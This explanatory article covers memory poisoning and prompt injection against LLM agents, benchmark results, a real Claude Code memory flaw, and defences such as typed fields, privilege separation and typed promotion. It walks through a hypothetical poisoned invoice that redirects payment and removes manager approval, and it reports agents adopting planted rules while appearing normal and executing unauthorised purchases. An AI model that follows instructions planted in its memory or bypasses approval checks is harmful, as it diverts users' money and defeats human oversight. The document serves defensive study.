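# Typed memory and provenance tracking as defences for LLM agents: what they protect against and what they do not

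## How an agent's saved notes become a way to attack it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment, in a loop until it finishes a task. Ordinary code, called the runtime, builds the prompt (all the text the model reads), executes the actions the model chooses and stores what the agent needs to keep. Language models don't carry anything over between sessions by themselves, and they can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers therefore give many agents a persistent memory, which holds information that the agent saves in one session and can read in later ones. An entry in this memory might be a user's preference, a fact about a customer or a procedure that worked last time. Entries are typically free text, with no restriction on their content.

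That freedom is useful, but it also exposes agents to attack. Agents take notes on web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. If a stranger's sentence ends up in those notes, it can steer the agent weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original document any more.

### Write, retrieve, act

An agent uses memory in three steps. In the write step, the agent saves something from the current session. In the retrieve step, the runtime picks entries from the store in a later session and pastes them into the prompt. In the act step, the model reads that prompt and chooses what to do. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this cycle. The runtime fetches entries before a session starts and places them in front of the user's request. When the session ends, the memory system receives a record of it, including whatever the agent's tools returned,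 and may extract facts from that record, reword them or merge them with older entries.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, W maps the agent's current context to an update of the store, and R maps a query to a set of entries. Neither W nor R takes the author of the text as an input.

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The developer's instructions, the user's request, an email and an old note all sit in that sequence, and nothing in its structure separates instructions from information. Dash and colleagues add that models cannot reliably work out which source a passage came from when several share a prompt. An email the agent has just fetched still carries some clues, since it arrives as the result of a tool call and looks like an email. A note saved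 from that email has lost those clues because the original is gone, the agent may have reworded its content, and the runtime inserts the note beside the user's real preferences.

A prompt injection is text, in material a model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Memory poisoning stores a harmful instruction or a false statement in an agent's memory. The two differ in persistence. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, explained to O'Flaherty in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while an assistant may recall a planted fact and act on it weeks later, when the attacker is no longer present.

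Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap a good deal. Attackers often use prompt injection to poison memory, and Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, treat persistent prompt injection as a single attack with four stages: injection, persistence, re-entry into a later prompt, and effect. But memory can also be poisoned without prompt injection, by a plausible lie that contains no instruction.

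### The invoice

For example, an agent might work as an accounts assistant at a small company, where it reads incoming invoices, keeps notes on suppliers and prepares payments. Company policy requires a manager to approve each payment. A clerk asks the assistant to file the day's invoices. One appears to come from a regular supplier, and the goods and amount look right, but an attacker has added a new bank account for the supplier and a remark that this supplier's invoices no longer need approval. The assistant files the invoice and saves both points in its notes, which look like details an accounts assistant should remember. No money moves that day, and the clerk sees a correctly filed invoice.

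Three weeks later another clerk asks the assistant to pay what the company owes this supplier. The runtime looks the supplier up in memory and pastes the note into the prompt. The prompt now contains a statement, in the assistant's own earlier wording, that the supplier has changed banks and that approval is unnecessary. The model calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number, without asking the manager for approval. The original invoice is in an archive folder and is not used in this session.

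The note does harm in two ways. The remark about approval is an instruction that changes the procedure the assistant follows, even though a supplier should have no say in it. The account number is a false value in the place where a true one would go. Suppliers do change banks, so the assistant can't simply ignore such news. A defence that restricts a slot to account numbers blocks the remark about approval but accepts the false number as readily as a true one.

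According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint also lists fake vendors and fake approval chains among the things an attacker could plant in an agent's saved notes. However, Forcepoint sells security products and illustrated the attack with its own proof of concept.

### How often planted text gets in, and what it does there

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure whether planted text gets into memory and whether it changes anything afterwards. They start from four channels through which agents write memory:

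- The agent saves something because text in front of it says to.
- The agent follows a standing policy from its developer to keep whatever seems relevant.
- The agent compresses a long conversation into a summary, when the session ends or the prompt fills up, and keeps the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure, or skill.

In the invoice case, wording such as "from now on" could directly trigger a save, while the agent would more likely save the account number because a changed account seems relevant.

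The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Dash and colleagues ran them on two agents, OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant) and HERMES (an agent from Nous Research that can write its own skills). In the table, "saved" is the share of cases in which the planted text, or a paraphrase of it, reached memory. "Took effect" is the share of those cases in which a later session reflected the planted text.

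| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: took effect | HERMES: saved | HERMES: took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An open instruction to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that fires when the user gives some common reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim, repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
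| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement that looks worth keeping | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | no such channel | no such channel | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

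Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the "saved" column alone, but an attacker who wants money needs both steps to succeed. Multiplying the two rates within each class and then averaging across classes gives a combined rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from their design. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, summarises sooner, and puts its memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Testing only one model is the study's main limitation, since another might give quite different results. Also, for email, Slack and web browsing, the test harness supplied the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted data, whereas a deployed agent would have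 fetched it with a tool.

Planted false statements were the least successful type of attack on OpenClaw, but Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they ran 486 cases on an OpenClaw-like agent with five different models. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for attacks meant to change an action and 6.8 percent for attacks on the agent's preferences. Across all attacks, the agent saved the planted content in 77.4 percent of attempts. The content re-entered a later prompt in 86.3 percent of those cases, and then had the intended effect in 64.6 percent. The end-to-end success rate was 41.9 percent.

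Some of this disagreement probably comes from the different set-ups. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the agent received a request aimed at a particular store, and some of those stores load into every prompt. MPBench instead left the agent to judge whether an unprompted statement was worth keeping. False values and instructions can both work as attacks, but neither study is enough to establish which is more dangerous.

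Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems that store information in quite different ways, inserting a single poisoned tool result into long runs of ordinary tasks. All five were susceptible, to varying degrees.

Filters that look for prompt injection catch only some attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf filters. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84.44 percent of attacks with explicit tell-tale patterns and 42.50 percent of attacks without them. A wrong account number on an otherwise normal invoice is an example of an attack with no such pattern.

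### Exposure, retention, adoption

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that is closer to the invoice example. It distinguishes exposure (the agent meets the planted rule), retention (the rule is in its memory afterwards) and adoption (a later decision follows the rule). After exposure, the researchers remove the planted content and open a new session for the later task, which never mentions the attacker's value. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

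Each of the four pairings was exposed 576 times to a rule hidden in outside content. The agents retained the rule in 75 to 92 percent of exposures (432 to 528) and adopted 59.38 to 76.39 percent of the retained rules in the later session. They adopted the rule in 49 to 63 percent of all exposures.

The retention figure needs a large caveat because the exposure task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got one follow-up prompt if the rule did not show up in memory. An assistant filing an invoice gets no such prompting. A smaller experiment by the same team is better evidence for that situation. Claude Code, running a different model, saw a web page once, with no follow-up, and only its memory files passed to the next session. When the page text asked the agent to remember a preference for one seller, the agent retained it in 60 percent of 240 cases and followed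 it later in 42.5 percent. When the page had no such request, the agent made the same choice in 2.5 percent.

Two of the twelve attack goals in the main experiment resemble the two halves of the invoice. Once the agents had retained the rule, they adopted a redirected payment destination in 77.90 percent of cases and a weakened authorisation policy in 67.85 percent, averaged over the four pairings. The match is imperfect because Wang and colleagues planted the destination as part of a standing rule, so the first figure does not isolate the effect of a false value on its own. They also scored the account named in a written summary, not an actual payment.

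In 55.71 percent of the cases with a retained rule, the agent adopted the attacker's choice in a later session while completing the legitimate task and showing no odd behaviour. An accounts clerk who checked only whether the task was done would have missed the attack.

### Outside the laboratory

MemoryTrap was a flaw in Claude Code, a released product that keeps notes in memory files on the user's computer. Researchers at Cisco found that the version they examined loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt, where text has the most influence on the model. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a downloaded code project and approved a routine installation. Code inside the installed package then overwrote the memory files. The planted notes affected the agent's answers in every project and session, even after a restart, and it began to recommend unsafe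 ways of storing secret keys as good practice.

Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install. The name MemoryTrap appears in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post on the site of OWASP, a software-security foundation. The post's author, who worked on the Cisco research, calls the fix the right one for the path the team found. Unlike in the invoice case, ordinary code wrote the harmful notes, not the model, so a check on the model's own saves would have missed them.

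Some companies already try to poison memory for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 legitimate companies to make AI assistants remember them favourably, often as a trusted source. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their effect varied between assistants and over time.

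There is less evidence of thefts like the invoice example. In November 2026 Kasabji told O'Flaherty that security researchers had mainly demonstrated the technique and that attackers did not yet use it widely.

One proposed defence builds trusted memory from typed fields, which are named slots that accept only values of a declared kind, such as a number or one item from a fixed list. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a design like this, in which the runtime controls what moves from untrusted notes into the typed store. The other defence keeps a record of each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it reached memory. The system in *MemLineage* (2026) attaches this record to every entry, along with links to the entries that entry was derived from.

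## What a typed field can keep out

A typed field protects an agent by leaving an attacker no space to write an instruction. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. An attacker has to express an instruction in language, and language takes up room.
3. Whole numbers, yes-or-no values (booleans) and choices from a fixed list offer no such room.
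4. If only these values pass from a stranger's document to the model that acts, the stranger's instructions stay behind.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built and tested three agents based on this argument. The argument holds fairly well, but only under conditions that a developer can easily miss.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

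Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also accepts the first step, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can fix the problem. A model converts every token into a vector (a list of numbers), and it uses the same conversion for the developer's text as for a stranger's. Pant and colleagues ask how well an ideal observer could tell, from one vector inside the model, which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

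½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same vectors equally often, and 1 when they have no vectors in common. The observer can avoid all errors only when TV is 1.

For single words the proof is easy, because developers and strangers use the same vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the two sets of vectors overlap. That's a big assumption, since the surrounding text is what a model would use to recognise an email as an email. The theorem also only rules out a guarantee, and gives no estimate of how often a real model fails.

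Recent models fail much less often than older ones. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 22,899 email attacks that had succeeded against older models in a public contest, and only 649 (2.83 percent) still worked. But an attacker can send many emails, so recent models still don't resist these attacks reliably.

One exception to the proof by Pant and colleagues is a design in which separate components process trusted and untrusted text and exchange information only through a constrained interface. A set of typed fields can be that interface.

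### How much room an instruction needs

A typed field can't keep out very much, because successful injections can be short. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a tool that automatically searches for injections that work. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, the successful injections from its basic sweep had a median length of 31 words, which is one or two sentences. Earlier attack methods had medians of 70 to 219 words.

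*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that only long injections succeed against the strongest models, and it builds a defence on that observation. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't act. At each step it may send a hint of at most 100 characters to a second agent, which does the work. In tests on software bugs with GPT-5.2, the untrusted text was the bug report. Ordinary injections succeeded 97.0 percent of the time against an undefended agent and never against the pair.

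Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used an automated search to write hints that might persuade the second agent, and they planted text in the bug report telling the first agent to copy such a hint word for word. In a separate test, the first agent copied the hint every time. In the full test, the second agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7 percent. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when each was rerun five times, so chance played a large part.

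That low figure can't be attributed to the length limit alone, because the design also screens each hint with an injection detector and warns the second agent not to treat hints as commands. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they found that the risk grew as they allowed longer hints. A short free-text field is safer than a long one, but it can still contain an instruction.

### Counting the bits in a field

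A field with N allowed values can carry at most log2 N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives this limit from information theory for any noiseless channel. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also rank types by how much they can carry, with booleans lowest, fixed lists next and strings, which have no limit, highest.

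| Field | Allowed values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A one-hour slot between 8 am and 5 pm, on any day of one week | 63 | 6.0 |
| A 14-digit bank account number | 10^14 | 46.5 |
| 100 characters of plain English text | 95^100 | 657 |

The account number can hold about as much information as seven characters of text, which is too little for an instruction to skip approval but enough to redirect a payment.

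Arrays (lists of values) are more of a problem, because they can carry more information with every item added. One of the agents Jacob and colleagues built passes on a list of suspicious places in a program. Each place consists of a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles. In a project with 4,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, that comes to about 35 bits per place, so 19 places can carry more information than 100 characters of text. An attacker could in principle encode a message in the file and line numbers and hope that the acting model decodes it.

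Jacob and colleagues call this a decoding attack and propose capping every array at a small length. They did not test such an attack, and it would require a model to read numbers as letters unprompted, which seems unlikely. Still, two of their three designs fit poorly with their own rule because they let the quarantined agent, which reads the attacker's text, choose the array's length.

A single integer with no upper limit has the same weakness, since a number of about 200 digits can hold as much information as those 100 characters. The study's list of safe types allows any integer, so a developer has to add a range.

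In persistent memory, limiting how much each entry can hold isn't enough either, because the runtime may paste dozens of entries into one prompt and their capacities add up. *Divide and Inject* (2026) examines whether agents can reassemble an injection from separate fragments. That could happen here if any of the fields hold text.

Numbers might also influence a model without encoding a message. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines a proposed link inside a model between particular numbers and particular animal names. Such a link might sway a choice between two words, but that is a much weaker influence than an instruction to skip an approval.

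### Structure without restriction

Developers often ask a model to reply in JSON, a standard format for records with named fields. A JSON record can match its schema and still hold almost any text. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* opens with an example that turns an email into a record with three plain strings (name, email address and plan of interest) and a yes-or-no field for whether the sender wants a demonstration. In the calendar example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, every field is a string or a list of strings.

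These examples give a program a record it can parse, as intended, but they don't protect anything. If the accounts assistant's schema has a string field called "note", the remark about approval fits in it.

Cheng and Tsao tested how well a structured format blocks attacks when the contents of its fields are not restricted. They took the 649 attacks that still worked on GPT-5-mini and had the agent first turn each email into a JSON summary with the sender, the subject, a free-text summary of the body and a list of action items. With this change alone, 92 of the attacks (14.18 percent) still made the agent send an email for the attacker. They explain that an attacker can manipulate the model into writing instructions into the free-text fields.

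Splitting the agent in two, so that the part that read the email had no tool for sending one, worked much better. Only 2 attacks (0.31 percent) succeeded against the split agent, and none succeeded when it also used the JSON summary. Even then, 63.7 percent of the summaries contained injected content, but the sending agent didn't act on it.

The JSON format probably protects less than the drop to 14.18 percent suggests. Cheng and Tsao chose these attacks because each had already worked once, and some would have failed on a second try without any defence. They also didn't test attacks written to survive the summary.

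OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* groups together fixed lists, fixed schemas and required field names as ways to close off free-form channels, and recommends all three. A fixed list does close such a channel, but a required field name restricts only the label, and the value can still be anything. The guide does warn that structured outputs and isolation reduce the risk without fully removing it.

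Even a restrictive schema needs ordinary code to check some of its limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to enforce a schema while the model writes. Anthropic's version does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers or a maximum length for arrays, so the runtime has to check those. OpenAI's version supports both, except on fine-tuned models.

Both companies also warn that a model may refuse a request, and that the refusal may not follow the schema. If the runtime forwards that refusal to the acting model, it passes on free text. *L3M* (2026) avoids this by requiring its reading model to answer a question about a web page with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The program around the model turns anything else, including a crash or a timeout, into "unclear". An attacker who takes over the reading model can therefore change only which of the three words the program passes on.

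### Three agents that pass only typed values

In Jacob and colleagues' design, type-directed privilege separation, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and only a privileged agent that never sees this text can choose actions. The design comes from the earlier Dual LLM pattern, in which the privileged agent can't read anything the quarantined one produces. Jacob and colleagues relax that rule so that the privileged agent can receive integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a list that the developer has vetted.

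The quarantined agent may also fill in opaque variables. The runtime stores these and can insert them into an email or a form, but the privileged agent can't read them.

Each of the three agents has an undefended and a defended version. The table shows utility without an attack, then the attack success rate.

| Agent | Model | Utility: undefended | Utility: defended | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended |
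|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros mostly confirm that the code worked as designed, because Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection per agent, and the privileged agent can't follow instructions in text it never receives. The utility figures are more informative because they show what an agent loses when it can't read the text.

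In the shopping task, the agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The simulated shop had about 1.2 million products, and the test used 500 requests. The attacker added an injection to a customer review to stop the agent from buying the right product. In the defended version, the quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The privileged agent saw the median of each score and the number of reviews.

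The defence didn't reduce utility, but this was an easy test because the agent probably never needed the reviews much. The shop rewards a purchase that matches the requested attributes and price, and it has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o. The defence also covers only the reviews, and the privileged agent still reads the rest of the product page as plain text, so a dishonest seller could presumably put an injection in the product description.

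In the calendar test, the agent arranged a meeting by email in 100 simulated pairs of people. The other person in each pair was the attacker and asked for the user's private calendar data. In the defended version, the quarantined agent converts the email thread into a list of time slots, each from a fixed set, and puts the meeting description into an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the slots with the user's calendar and either proposes new times or books the meeting. The agent needs little more than time slots from those emails, so it is unsurprising that the defence did not reduce its performance. The one-point gain amounts to a single email thread.

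The bug-fixing agent repaired 180 real bugs in open-source software. The attacker put text in the bug report telling the agent to create an unrelated file. In the defended version, a quarantined agent reads the report and passes on only one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code. A planning agent, which sees only these values and the code, writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one and returns only its number.

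The defended agent fixed 81 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the role of natural language in bug reports. A report typically explains what the program should have done and often includes an example that reproduces the fault. A category such as "type error" and a range of lines indicate where the agent should look, but they don't specify the correct behaviour.

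Hu and colleagues' tests with hints support this explanation. On a different selection of 232 bugs from the same benchmark, an agent that received nothing from the report fixed none of them. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed 62.5 percent, about the same as the 61.2 percent that an undefended agent fixed. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent could get a new hint at every step, for a total of far more than 100 characters. But short text hints evidently restore what the typed values had removed, along with some of the risk.

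Schemas also take work to design. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for development and report considerable testing before they settled on the fields for the bug-fixing agent.

### Names, addresses and links

Much of what an agent needs to remember, such as a new customer's name or street address, has to be stored as a string rather than as a number or an item from a fixed list. Format checks on these strings help less than they seem to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools can both require a valid email address, but the part before the @ sign can spell out a phrase, and a valid web address can contain a whole sentence after the domain name.

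Sometimes a developer can replace the string with a choice from a fixed list. The accounts assistant can pick the supplier from the company's own register instead of copying the name from the invoice. The developer can also restrict the amount to a number, the due date to a calendar date, and the account number to a fixed count of digits. An entry made of these four fields has no field for the remark about approval, so the assistant can't save the remark, but it can still save the false account number.

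The developer still has to choose the fields with care. Suppose the schema also has a yes-or-no field for whether this supplier's invoices need approval, and the assistant fills it in from the invoice. An attacker who controls the invoice can then remove the approval requirement by changing one bit. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let a boolean from untrusted text influence a consequential action, because a boolean limits the attacker's influence to one bit. That is reasonable for whether an email contains a meeting request, but a bad idea for whether invoices need approval.

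Opaque variables are another way to handle names and addresses. The runtime can print a supplier's name on a payment form without showing it to the model. This works as long as the model doesn't have to reason about the name and nobody feeds the form back to the model later.

### References that lead back to hostile text

A file number or a record ID is only an integer, but an agent can open what it points to. In the bug-fixing design, the runtime replaces each file number with the file's path, and the privileged agent then reads the whole file. This was safe in the experiment because the attacker controlled only the bug report and the code was clean. In a project that accepts files from strangers, an attacker could hide an injection in one of those files and write a bug report that leads the agent to it, and every value in the handoff would still be valid.

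The accounts assistant could have the same problem. A careful developer might add a field with the archive number of the original invoice, so that someone can check the details later. Three weeks later, the assistant prepares the payment and uses the number to open the invoice and check the details. The remark about approval is now in its prompt, in the attacker's own words. To prevent this, the runtime would have to send the archived invoice through the quarantined reader every time the assistant opens it.

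The calendar design may have a similar weakness. The privileged agent never reads the meeting's description, but the runtime writes it into the calendar event, and the attacker can influence its contents. The privileged agent can also read that calendar. The next time the user asks for a meeting, the agent may well load the week's events, including their descriptions, and read the attacker's text as part of the user's own data. This is an inference from the design. Jacob and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed the problem because they ran single tasks, in which no agent had to read anything stored by an earlier task.

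## How a runtime admits typed entries to trusted memory

After a developer chooses the fields, the system still needs a way to select which entries later sessions will load. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that memory systems keep what seems salient or compresses well, without checking whether a record has a source, a scope and a level of authority that later steps can verify.

Typed promotion is a stricter approach. It is part of RTW-A, which Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang proposed in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* as a defence against worms. Worms are planted texts that make an agent save them, reload them later and pass them to other agents.

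### The promotion rule

RTW-A splits long-term memory into two stores. The model's notes, automatic summaries, tool results and outside content can go only into a candidate store, which the runtime never loads into a prompt automatically. Later sessions load a separate trusted store. A candidate entry c can enter the trusted store only by promotion, under this rule:

Promote(c) = 1 ⟺ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

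The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failed condition keeps an entry out. The symbol ⟺ means "if and only if", so an entry that meets every condition qualifies without any further judgement. The conditions work as follows:

- Schema(c) requires the entry to fit a schema that the runtime has registered. Zha and Wang list what has to fail here: free-form instructions for the future, tool permissions, policy changes, rules that affect other users, executable commands and rules about outside communication.
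- SourceAllowed(c) requires the entry to come from a source that the policy accepts.
- ScopeAllowed(c) limits where the entry will apply. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a concrete set of scopes: one agent, a team of agents, a customer's whole environment, or a restricted scope with its own policy.
- Auth(c) ≤ A_max puts a ceiling on the entry's authority, meaning how much weight it may carry in later decisions. Trusted memory is for low-authority entries only.
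- TTL(c) ≤ T_max limits the entry's lifetime ("time to live"), so every entry expires.

Zha and Wang leave the schemas, the list of allowed sources and the scale of authority to the developer. When a session starts, the runtime prints the promoted fields in a fixed format and leaves out the candidate's original text and the evidence behind it.

In the invoice example, the remark about approval fails the schema check and stays in the candidate store.

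The false account number is well formed, so it passes the schema check. Whether the runtime admits it then depends mainly on the source check. If the policy accepts bank details from invoices, the remaining conditions are unlikely to block the number, because it applies to only one supplier and any lifetime long enough to be useful will extend past the next payment in three weeks.

A developer could block a false account number at the authority ceiling by classing bank details as high authority, since they determine where money goes. The assistant then couldn't store a supplier's real account number either and would have to look it up in another system for each payment, which may well be the better design.

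### Configuration files, task notes and fresh documents

Promotion covers only long-term memory. An agent also reads configuration files, notes on the current task, ordinary files and new outside material, and RTW-A treats each of these differently.

Configuration files that define the agent's identity, policies or core rules are sealed, so the agent cannot write to them while it runs. Administrators change them through a separate trusted channel, such as a signed update. The company's rule that a manager approves each payment belongs in a sealed file.

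For notes on a task in progress, the runtime grants a lease, which is permission to write for a fixed interval. These notes have low authority and a short life, and they must not specify future tool calls, permission changes or policies for later sessions. Zha and Wang don't explain how the runtime would enforce that restriction if the notes are free text.

RTW-A distinguishes two ways of reading ordinary files. In an opaque read, ordinary code opens the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the file is valid. An exposed read gives the model the contents or an open-ended description of them. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because a poisoned file has no effect on the agent's choices until the model reads it.

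The runtime marks a file as tainted if it came from outside or if a model wrote it after reading untrusted material. It then applies this rule:

Tainted(f) ∧ R↑(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny

Here R↑(f) is an exposed read of file f, and HighCap means the session can still take high-risk actions. Ordinary code could still check the arithmetic on an archived invoice, for example, as long as it returned only "valid" or "invalid".

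An accounts assistant has to read new invoices, so the runtime can't refuse every read that exposes the model to outside material. It allows the read and then reduces the agent's permissions. The model can still summarise, classify and extract information, but high-risk actions fail or require approval until the runtime resets the context or a procedure outside the model clears the taint. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands, using network tools and writing to trusted memory. The list doesn't name payments, so a developer should add them.

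Removing permissions permanently is a poor substitute. On one agent framework, the worm still persisted when Zha and Wang disabled messaging, and it still spread when they disabled file writing. Only disabling both stopped the worm from persisting and spreading, but this also prevented the agent from doing its job.

Temporary restrictions can block legitimate actions too. *MemLineage* tested a rough stand-in for this approach, in which any untrusted text taints the whole prompt. This rule blocked all 13 legitimate actions in tests where the prompt mixed trusted and untrusted material. Under it, an accounts assistant that had read an invoice could not pay any bill in the same session without approval. Finer taint tracking can allow some of those actions.

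### The theorem and its assumptions

Zha and Wang prove that, under RTW-A, no attacker-controlled content can complete the following chain across any sequence of agents or files:

W^τ(f, t_w) ≺ R↑(f, t_r) ≺ A^H(t_a)

W^τ is a tainted write to file f, R↑ is an exposed read of the same file, A^H is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "happens before". The proof has two cases. If the tainted content is already in a file, the runtime withholds that file from the model. If the content arrives directly from outside, the model may read it, but the runtime then blocks high-risk actions.

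The result depends on several assumptions:

- The runtime controls every exposed read and every high-risk action.
- Taint labels persist between sessions and stay with a file even if its path changes.
- The runtime knows at the start which files are clean.
- Everything a model writes after reading untrusted material counts as tainted.
- Only a procedure outside the model can clear taint.

The proof's first case is slightly imprecise, because the actual rule refuses an exposed read only while high-risk actions are available. The conclusion still holds, since a session without those actions cannot complete the chain. Approval is a bigger exception, because the proof assumes that the runtime refuses high-risk actions after an untrusted read, but the policy lets someone approve them. A manager who approves without checking can therefore complete the chain.

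Software outside the agent can also violate the assumptions. In the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, an installed package overwrote the memory files directly. Zha and Wang acknowledge that an agent with unmanaged access to the file system would need extra enforcement from the operating system or a container. *Membrane* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own memory system, where entries inserted directly into the store skip validation but get the same default authority as validated ones.

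### What the tests measured

Zha and Wang demonstrated their worm on three open-source frameworks and tested RTW-A on one of them. The defence blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, and they report that the agents continued to answer requests, update memory and send messages. They do not report the number of attempts, success rates or the share of legitimate tasks completed. They are withholding the figures on delay until the affected developers have had time to respond.

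The defence was well suited to these attacks because a worm has to carry instructions for copying itself, and a schema without free text leaves little room for them. None of the demonstrated attacks planted a plausible false value, such as a wrong account number, and Zha and Wang report no attack written specifically to pass the promotion checks. In describing the test, they also mention a check for injection patterns that does not appear in the promotion rule, so it is unclear whether the schema alone would have rejected every payload.

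Other work shows what a fuller evaluation could include. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measures how often a defence blocks harmless content and how many extra tokens it uses. *MemPoison* (2026) compares, across ten models, defences that check entries before admitting them. These defences substantially reduced the effect of poisoning, but their relative strength varied between model families.

*SMSR* (2026) tested a check that resembles those in RTW-A, requiring a valid signature when an entry enters memory. Without the check, attacks with unsigned entries succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time. A content filter reduced this only to between 87 and 100 percent, while the signature check reduced it to zero. The check accepted signed entries whatever they contained, so the protection it gives depends on who is allowed to sign.

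A schema check alone is much weaker evidence that an entry is safe. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested, without an attacker, seven models that kept records of who was allowed to make purchases, change computer systems or place trades. After each batch of messages, a model updated the records, and ordinary code checked them against a schema. Another model then acted on the finished records.

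The acting model carried out 27.7 percent of the unauthorised requests with typed records, compared with 14.9 percent with free-text records. Both rates were close to 1 percent when the first model could read the whole history at once, so the errors came mostly from repeated updating.

In one case, a buyer had permission to spend up to $9,500 on computing and storage. The model copied details from messages that granted no permission, so the typed record also included managed support and set the limit at $18,000. Every field was valid. RTW-A would not admit permissions to trusted memory, so this case did not test the whole defence, but it shows that a schema check can pass an entry whose contents are wrong.

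Cerruti and colleagues also tried a source filter, which deleted any record that cited someone without the power to grant permission. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because the filter deleted many valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that power. A developer who implements SourceAllowed will have to decide how to treat entries with several sources, and a strict rule could block many legitimate actions.

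### Promotion clears taint

Zha and Wang list typed promotion as one of the procedures that can clear taint, so the runtime treats the false account number as clean once it passes the promotion checks. Three weeks later, a new session loads it from trusted memory. The agent has read nothing that the runtime treats as untrusted, so it keeps all its permissions and can make the payment.

The theorem does not rule this out, because its proof covers tainted writes and the write to trusted memory no longer counts as tainted. The theorem is worded to cover all "attacker-controlled content", which is broader than what the proof establishes, since the attacker chose this number and it still reached a payment.

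This weakness would be hard to remove without making the memory useless. If promoted entries stayed tainted, loading them would restrict the agent's permissions at the start of every session. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the promotion checks. Of the five conditions, only SourceAllowed depends on where a value came from, and none tests whether the value is true.

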